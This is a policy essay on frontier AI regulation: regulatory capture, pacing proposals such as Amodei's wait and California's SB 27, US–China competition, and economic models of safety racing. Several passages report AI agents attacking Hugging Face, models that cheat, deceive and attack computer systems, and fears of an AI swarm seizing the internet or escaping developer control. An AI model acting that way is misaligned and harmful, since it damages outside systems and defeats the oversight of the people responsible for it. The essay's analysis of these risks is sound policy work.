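The response of major AI developers to California's SB 1047 is evidence against the view that they want the strictest rules available. The bill would have created a state board to regulate frontier models and made developers meet testing and reporting requirements before training or releasing one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after lawmakers made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

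Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the next bill, SB 53. None of them is an AI company. The California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. These opponents represent many businesses, so their position doesn't show what every large developer wanted. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it became law.

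Anthropic's support for the law is the best evidence for Sacks's version, but the law would do little to hold back start-ups because it exempts nearly all of them. Since Anthropic had already published a safety framework, the law would mainly have put pressure on large rivals that did less. Its support might still be self-interested, but it isn't an attempt to keep small firms out.

The history of SB 53 fits the other critics' account somewhat better, because the final law was milder than the earlier proposals, but this doesn't prove that companies weakened it. After vetoing an earlier bill, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations, which lawmakers may simply have found persuasive.

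By late 2026 the companies were asking for more safety measures. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reports that in September Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were raising alarms about safety, while critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation. Sacks might see this as the regulatory capture strategy he described a year earlier. But by then models had attacked real organizations and the government had delayed two releases, so developers had other good reasons to change their minds. They may also have expected regulation whatever they said, and wanted to influence its details.

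People who move between policy work and industry could also help companies influence the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Another of the report's writers went to the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves aren't evidence that anyone changed their advice to please a future employer, and some such moves are unavoidable because there are few experts.

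### Who has gained and who has lost

The market for frontier models was concentrated before any of these laws took effect. In 2023, The Future Society counted only six private companies that had trained models above 10^24 operations. Bornstein and Bedi argue that competing with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would require tens of billions of dollars in chips and billions more each year to run the models. A compliance cost of a few million dollars is a minor obstacle by comparison. They also describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost, so a newcomer can sometimes avoid the largest expense. Compliance would take a larger share of such a company's budget, but probably not enough to stop it.

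Anthropic and OpenAI lost most visibly from government action in 2026, when both had to keep a finished model from the public. If Anthropic had been trying to capture the government, it was not succeeding. But the June interventions used export controls and informal requests rather than the laws developers had asked for, so they provide little evidence about who would gain from those laws.

Among companies that don't build models, it is easier to guess which will benefit from regulation. Auditors in Illinois will have guaranteed customers from 2028, and law firms already have new rules to explain. Both stand to gain from complicated requirements, which would hurt small developers more than large ones. Lawmakers who worry about regulatory capture should therefore watch auditors and law firms as well as developers.

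California's law has been in force for less than a year and the EU's duties for general-purpose models for little more than one, so it is too early to expect clear effects on competition. Researchers could look for developers that stop just below a threshold. If an unusual number of models used slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, or several developers reported revenue just under $500 million, the duties would probably be more expensive than estimated. Researchers could also compare how many new companies train frontier models before and after the laws, although they would have to separate the laws' effect from the much larger effect of changes in computing prices.

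The capture argument is more convincing for the EU's high-risk product rules, where a firm of ten people could face €200,000 in compliance costs, than for the American frontier laws, which exempt that firm. Licensing would threaten competition more than either. A new developer could probably afford $1 million for compliance, but might not survive a year's wait for approval from officials who know its largest rivals well.

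## Deliberate slowing and competition between countries

In 2026 a growing number of people inside the industry asked for rules that would slow AI development. Critics of regulation often assume that a rule is bad if it slows development, but these people count slower research as a benefit and mostly worry that the delay would be too short. Their opponents reply that other countries would use the delay to catch up.

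### The July letter and Amodei's two essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it soon had more than 1,200 signatures, including some from senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary, though the statement would not slow anything by itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the statement and said AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

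The employees appealed to the government partly because their employers have little reason to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had already used a similar argument to defend loosening the company's safety rules. He said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on, according to Fortune (2026).

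In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

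The essay proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The first step would slow research only a little, but without it nobody could verify that a company was keeping to a limit. Anthropic committed to that step alone. Amodei stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and the November sequel calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

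That sequel also proposes making a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The developer could still sell the new model immediately, and its researchers could keep working with the previous one. The proposal therefore aims to slow research without delaying sales, which is almost the reverse of what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

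Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect these steps to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

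### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait for a new model delays research by less than 60 days, because work continues with the older model. If the new model would make research 25% faster, researchers using the old model do in 60 days what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they lose 12 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 30. In general, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − *s*/*n*) days, where *s* is the speed of research with the old model and *n* the speed with the new one. These losses add up over successive models, and they grow if each model speeds up research more than the last.

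The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has made more detailed estimates. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is a little low.

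Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked instead at superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay its arrival by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of figures are broadly consistent, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results are not independent confirmation. Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only significant improvements, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

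Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would provide far less time than that. Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. If these forecasts are roughly right, the critics have the stronger argument, and the agency's power to lengthen the wait would matter more than the wait's initial length.

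### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, on 7 December 2026. California's attorney general, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor it, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Unlike SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure, SB 27 is meant to slow research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports it for that reason and says a bill like it would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. Another new California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

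SB 27 has two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe them:

- **A cap on research computing.** A very large developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A lag on internal use.** For a set period after a frontier model last changed, a very large developer could not use it to automate frontier research or use its output to improve frontier training methods. It could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work.

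The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag, so it is unclear how strict it would be. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, so nearly all start-ups would be exempt.

Because the cap is a percentage, research computing could still grow. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 600,000 for research. A 40% cap would cut this to 400,000. If the developer doubled its stock of chips every year, it would have 600,000 for research again after about seven months, and would stay about seven months behind where it would have been without the cap. It would also have more chips for serving customers, which might make its products cheaper or faster.

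The cap would be harder on a lab with few customers. A lab that used 95% of its chips for research would have to leave more than half of them idle, find customers or do much more safety work, while an established company with millions of users might hardly be affected. SB 27 could therefore protect incumbents from a well-funded newcomer even though it exempts start-ups. Mowshowitz rejects the charge of regulatory capture because the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. They would be worse off than with no law, but they might still lose less than a research lab would.

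Lifland and colleagues also support the bill, and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they find several serious gaps. The biggest is that neither mechanism covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. As training methods improve, a new model below that threshold could outperform the older, larger model a developer would otherwise have to use during the lag. Developers could also let start-ups do some of their research. Independent verification of companies' reports on how they divide their computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

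They think the bill might provide an extra year, but call that estimate "quite optimistic". From July 2027, the bill would also let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of progress in other ways. Federal law could override all of these measures. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with California's proposals.

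### Whether the time is worth its cost

The economic case for slowing depends on irreversible harms. If a company can cheaply recall a product that turns out to be faulty, it makes sense to sell it and learn from complaints. But if a fault might kill millions of people, it can be worth delaying the product and giving up some benefits to check for it first.

Suppose a one-year delay costs society $100 billion in lost benefits. Without the delay, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of permanent damage, for an expected loss of $200 billion. The delay is worthwhile if researchers would use the year to prevent more than half of such disasters. Preventing 80% would reduce the expected loss by $160 billion, while preventing 20% would reduce it by only $40 billion. If officials could limit the damage to $500 billion by withdrawing the model, the expected loss without a delay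 would be only $10 billion, and the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if the research prevented every disaster.

More generally, a delay is worthwhile if *qpL* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *L* the loss, *q* the share of disasters that the extra time would prevent and *B* the benefit given up by waiting. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about *q*. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these faults directly. This is a good reason to think *q* has risen, but *q* may still be low. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent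 AI safe, even with AI's help.

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, which could be enormous. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-month delay in reaching that point would lead to about 500,000 more deaths.

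The proposals would probably delay medical progress less than they would delay AI research. Under both Amodei's wait and SB 27's lag, biologists could use a new model as soon as its developer released it, though they would get the next model somewhat later.

People also discover faults by using AI, so slowing down could mean learning less. This is a stronger objection to delaying releases than to restricting internal use, because millions of customers would still be using the new model while internal use was restricted. The objection would also apply to a moratorium on training, since researchers could keep studying existing models but couldn't learn about problems that appear only in more capable ones.

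### Would slowing hand the lead to China?

Even if a worldwide slowdown would be worth its cost, a national one might not be. The argument from competition has four steps:

1. Rules slow the developers in the country that adopts them.
2. Foreign rivals do not slow down.
3. The lead therefore passes to the foreign rivals.
4. AI becomes less safe as a result.

Supporters of pacing take this argument seriously. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and scale up faster. This shows that the company considers the danger real, but not that it considers it likely, because companies list almost any conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves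 from lawsuits.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, most directly disputes the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that technological leads don't last, that good regulation often helps innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes every country less secure.

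**Do rules slow domestic developers?** This depends on the rule. A duty to publish a safety framework costs a frontier developer a tiny share of its budget and needn't delay anything. Abiri adds that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. That may be a good defense of SB 53, but not of SB 27, whose supporters want it to slow research. Supporters of pacing have to accept that their rules slow domestic developers and dispute a later step in the argument.

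China already regulates AI before release, and in some ways more heavily than the United States does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service capable of influencing public opinion. Applicants have commonly said the process takes several months, and those who fail have to fix the problems and try again.

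Under 2024 guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, the assessment requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and infringement of privacy. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer. The last requirement limits false positives, and the American frontier laws have no such limit.

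Chinese developers therefore face regulation, as American ones do. But China's rules mainly control what a chatbot tells the public, including about politics, and they don't apply to research or to models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese developer waiting for approval can use its new model to build the next one, which Amodei's wait and SB 27 would prevent. The second step of the argument still holds for the pace of research.

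Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, and he welcomes an American agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. There is no direct evidence about whether China would respond to the pause by slowing down or by using the time to catch up.

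The same argument applies within the United States. One skeptic told Scientific American that, leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". A national law would solve that problem, because Musk's company would have to obey it too.

Whether a deliberate slowdown would pass the lead to China depends on how large the lead is. Abiri cites a performance gap that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but those figures end in early 2025, and a difference in benchmark scores is a poor measure of how many months of work separate two developers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap can be much smaller on a particular task. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

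The table subtracts three possible delays from those gaps. The first, two months, is Lifland's estimate of the delay to full automation of AI research under a 60- to 90-day wait. The second, five months, is the upper estimate for white-collar work, and the third, 12 months, is the optimistic estimate for SB 27.

| American lead before slowing | After a 2-month delay | After a 5-month delay | After a 12-month delay |
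|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind | 8 months behind |
| 7 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| 14 months | 12 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

Amodei's proposed wait would probably reduce the American lead, while a year's delay would probably eliminate it if China carried on as before. This calculation may overstate the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might progress more slowly with less to copy. But under both proposals American companies could keep selling their newest models, so Chinese developers would still have plenty to study.

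The United States could also lengthen its lead by slowing China. Amodei argued in January that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced AI chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In November he asked Congress to pass three bills tightening chip export controls, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and said America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The chip gap is much longer than the gap between models, which may give some support to his claim about America's lead but also shows that a shortage of chips hasn't kept Chinese models years behind.

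Abiri would say that there is little point in protecting a lead that lasts only months. This was fairly convincing when models improved at a steady pace, because the follower soon reached the same level. It is less convincing if AI is speeding up AI research. A developer whose models double its research speed does in seven months what would take a rival without such models 14 months, so a modest lead could grow. Such acceleration is Amodei's main reason for slowing down, and it is also the best reason to fear losing the lead.

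**Would AI become less safe?** The last step assumes that the new leader would be more dangerous than the old one. Americans and their allies have an obvious reason to think so when it comes to military power and espionage. But an accident in which an AI system escapes its developer's control could do as much damage whether the developer is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Abiri similarly argues that fewer safeguards would increase the risk of misuse, by giving more people the ability to make biological weapons and giving adversaries better tools for information warfare.

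A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. A country seven months ahead can spend three months testing and repairing its models and still be first. If it refuses to spend any time on this for fear of losing the race, the lead adds little to safety. This is a strong argument for a short, deliberate slowdown by the leader, but it weakens as the lead shrinks, and it can't justify the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland accepts that a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

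### The British government's objection

A country without frontier developers of its own may fear that regulation will limit its access to frontier models. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC that a national AI law would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost that access as a result. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that no single country could solve the problem by passing a law, because companies develop the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a time lag, in China. He was rejecting calls for compulsory independent testing as well as for a slowdown, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026).

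Reynolds is right that a British law could do little to slow American research. Britain could forbid an American company to sell an untested model to British customers, but the company could keep developing it in California. The law might still protect British users from a badly tested product, but not from an attack by someone using that product abroad.

His warning about access is harder to assess. A developer might well skip or postpone a British launch to avoid a test that only Britain required. Europe's experience with Bard and Apple Intelligence makes this plausible, and Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because its market is smaller. But developers already let AISI test their models before release, and a law that required little more than this would give them little reason to avoid Britain. Britain would be most likely to lose access if it required a demanding test with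 a long wait for results. It has already lost access once without any British law, because of the American order against Fable 5.

The government would rather seek an international agreement first, and plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, an agreement there could in principle slow developers that British law can't cover. But it may come late, since Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts all put the full automation of AI research in 2027, and Britain's presidency lasts until the end of that year.

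Reynolds's argument doesn't apply in places where companies build frontier models. California can regulate research directly because much of it happens there, and a company can't cut the state off from its models as easily as it could cut off Britain. The company could move some of its work to another state, which is one reason to prefer a federal law. Under a federal law, foreign competition would be the only remaining reason not to slow down.

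## Economic models of safety rules among competing developers

Jared Kaplan's argument that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping alone can apply to much smaller sacrifices, such as the cost of a safety test. Even if every developer would earn more if they all tested their products, each might skip the tests for fear of losing customers to rivals that skipped them. Economists use simplified models to work out when a compulsory rule would solve this problem and when it would make matters worse.

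### Two firms and one test

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If both test or both skip testing, they split the market equally. If only one tests, the other launches first and takes the whole market. Testing costs 5 and makes a product safe, while an untested product has a 20% chance of failing and becoming worthless.

If both firms test, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. If both skip testing, each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40. A firm that skips while its rival tests expects 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the rival loses the 5 it spent on testing.

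| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A earns 45, B earns 45 | A loses 5, B earns 80 |
| Firm A skips | A earns 80, B loses 5 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Firm A earns more by skipping testing, whether or not firm B tests. It earns 80 instead of 45 if B tests, and 40 instead of losing 5 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 40 each. A law that made both firms test would raise each firm's profit to 45. The firms could agree to test, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement.

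The law raises profits only if testing costs each firm less than 10, the average loss per firm when both skip testing. If the test costs 12, each firm earns 38 under the law, compared with an expected 40 without testing. An ineffective test can also eliminate the gain. If a test costs 5 and prevents only half the failures, each firm expects to earn 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40, the same as without testing.

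The result also depends on how much business a firm wins by launching first. If a firm that skipped testing while its rival tested won only 54% of the market, it would expect to earn about 43, less than the 45 it could earn by testing. It would also earn slightly more by testing if its rival skipped (41 instead of 40), so both firms would test without a law. Anthropic seems to have lost far less than its whole market when Fable 5 was suspended, so real firms may have less incentive to skip a quick test than the firms in the example.

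The calculation so far includes only the firms' profits. Suppose each failure also does 100 of damage to other people. Each untested product then causes expected damage of 20, so testing is worthwhile for society if it costs each firm less than 30, rather than 10. If the test costs 12, a law requiring it would cost each firm 2 on net and save other people 20 per firm. The firms would have good reason to oppose the law even though the public would gain much more than they would lose.

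Making firms pay for the damage might not be enough. If only one firm skipped testing and had to pay 100 for a failure, it would still expect 80 − 20 = 60, more than the 45 it would expect from testing. Courts would have to charge more than 225 per failure before each firm would test regardless of what its rival did, and a start-up might not have that much money.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

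Many AI products pass through two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular job, such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how such companies divide the work of making a product safe. It assumes that revenue rises with safety, that the companies share the revenue, and that each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

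In the basic example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If the developer and the specialist have agreed to split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If a law then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference before it can sell anything. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist's profit falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

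With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, so the law changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Regulating both companies can work much better. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to bring the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies couldn't rely on private promises instead, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation even if it doesn't keep out smaller rivals.

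The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act concentrated on high-risk uses, which is roughly the arrangement that can backfire in this economic model. The final Act also covers general-purpose AI models. But the economic model includes the assumption that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. A small medical software company probably can't repair a frontier AI model's tendency to attack outside computer systems, so a law that relied on the company to do so might drive it out of business.

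Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a similar model, where one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The firms pay for these accidents and the developer doesn't, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

The models disagree because their downstream companies respond differently when the developer does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, unless a legal minimum forces it to make up a shortfall. The firms in Tsoy's model aim for a particular level of safety and will make up a shortfall without a law. A legal minimum below that level therefore changes nothing, and the developer can't use it to shift more of the work onto the firms. Tsoy attributes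 the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, unlike in the two-firm example. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, whereas the careful firm in the two-firm example launches late and loses everything. Whether competition helps or harms safety thus depends partly on whether customers and courts punish accidents faster than the market rewards an early launch.

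The developer may still spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, it charges a flat subscription, and the results of its safety work grow with the square root of its spending. As long as its customers also invest in safety, it spends only a quarter of what would maximize the industry's profit. A moderate legal safety minimum for the developer would then raise that profit. A very strict one would still make the products safer, but it would reduce profits, and firms might stop using AI or the developer might leave the market.

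Tsoy also considers moving liability from the firms to the developer. If total liability stays the same, safety doesn't change, because the developer charges higher fees. Increasing total liability can raise safety spending, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest.

Both papers assume that safety benefits developers financially, either by raising revenue or by reducing expensive accidents. In the experiment with automated financial advisers, certification hardly changed how much people invested. If customers for AI products behave similarly, a rule that makes products safer may not raise revenue enough to cover its cost. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, so the results apply better to chatbots than to tests for biological weapons.

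### When developers race for one prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the first developer to reach some advanced form of AI wins a single large prize. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

If every developer takes the risk, each expects *s*(1 − *p*) times what it would get if all were careful. They are therefore better off being careful when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a developer that is careless alone wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster. In the model, where developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, they settle on safe behavior only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). Regulation helps when the risk lies between these two values:

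| Speed gained by ignoring safety | Safety rules make developers worse off | Safety rules help | Developers are careful anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Risk below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 50% | Risk below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 100% | Risk below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |

A rule helps over a wider range of risks when safety takes less time. The range also widens with more developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one will be careless and win. These results favor rules that add little delay, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, provided they reduce the risk.

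Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. They consider disasters that hurt the other developers in the race, but not harm to the public. Under those assumptions, the second column implies that developers should accept a 30% risk of disaster to work 50% faster. Counting harm to the public would lower the level of risk at which regulation starts to help, possibly by a lot.

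The length of the race also matters. If the prize is far off, developers earn most of their money from the products they sell along the way, and the risk of losing those earnings makes them careful. Some are more careful than is good for the group, and strict monitoring makes this worse. Han and colleagues conclude that a government might need to encourage risk-taking in such cases. This conclusion seems less relevant to frontier AI in 2026, when many developers expect major advances soon.

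Experiments can test whether people behave as race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Players chose unsafe development more readily when they fell behind. If executives react the same way, a rule that reassures each company that its rivals are also testing could make all of them more careful.

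Such games leave out some important dangers, though. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a version in which only the winner risks a setback, and the loser keeps its earnings however recklessly it behaved. Real developers can do damage without winning, as happened when OpenAI's unreleased prototype attacked Hugging Face.

### Safety rules that leave speed alone

Economists usually worry about harm that a business imposes on other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes that harm from a disaster that would hit every competing developer, including the one that caused it. A developer has a selfish reason to avoid such a disaster, but it may still take too much risk because it ignores its rivals' losses.

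Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that if each developer devotes 50% to research, the advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

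A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard *H* by about 0.083, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*. The developers as a group would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.0025. About nine-tenths of the individual developer's higher requirement comes from the value of getting ahead of its rivals.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits led every developer to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though developers would also raise their research share to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. With the same amount of safety work and a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4%. Safety rules can therefore help without slowing anyone down, but developers may offset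 some of the benefit by going faster.

The model's results also partly contradict Kaplan's point that slowing down alone would help nobody. If one developer slowed down alone to the common level, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

These precise figures depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that developers would spend half their computing power on research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model produces that 50% research share.

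The ideal common limit is also extreme, at 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. Gan's calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. A common limit of 7.7% would delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months and reduce the risk to 47%. California's SB 27 would limit the same quantity.

The case for slowing down depends on what developers learn in the extra time. If safety research taught them nothing, the extra time would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and a common rule in Gan's model wouldn't slow anyone down.

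### Can developers restrain themselves?

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a fixed research share and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

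Suppose a firm racing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, while safety research advances at half that speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5% a year, the firms race. If it is above 10%, they can keep to a safe pace, and a permanent race is not stable. Between 5% and 10%, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

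In this middle range, the government might only need to help the firms start pacing, because once both are pacing, neither would gain by speeding up. At higher risks, the firms might not need help. This result is more optimistic than that of Gan's model, in which developers race despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, probably because Fudenberg and Koh's firms know that a rival will respond if they speed up.

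If a firm can hide its newest model for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could solve this problem by revealing internal progress. Evaluators could then be useful even if they never found a fault, which supports Amodei's proposal to place them inside every frontier company. But CAISI's confidential reports to a single developer wouldn't help sustain pacing, because the developer's rivals wouldn't see them.

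The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also care only about their own profits, so they might accept a 4% annual risk of disaster that everyone else would find unacceptable. The model shows when companies could restrain themselves, but it doesn't show whether the public should be satisfied with the level of risk that remains.

Publicity might replace some regulation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a model in which the threat of bad press can push developers toward safe products, but not if coverage is unreliable or safety costs too much. CAISI's pause on publishing its reviews weakens this pressure because journalists can't report accurately on tests they haven't seen.

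### Numbers the models need

In all the models, a rule can benefit the companies it restricts if each is tempted to cut corners and all suffer when everyone does. Rules can also do more harm than good. But the papers share many assumptions about selfish, calculating firms, so their similar results are not independent evidence that real developers behave this way.

To decide whether a particular testing law would help, officials would need to know how likely an untested AI model is to cause serious harm and how much of that harm the test would prevent. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe in this literature range from 5% to 75%, and the conclusions of several economic models reverse within that range. Some safeguards have become much harder to break, but nobody knows how much outside testing contributed or how many attacks the improvement will prevent.

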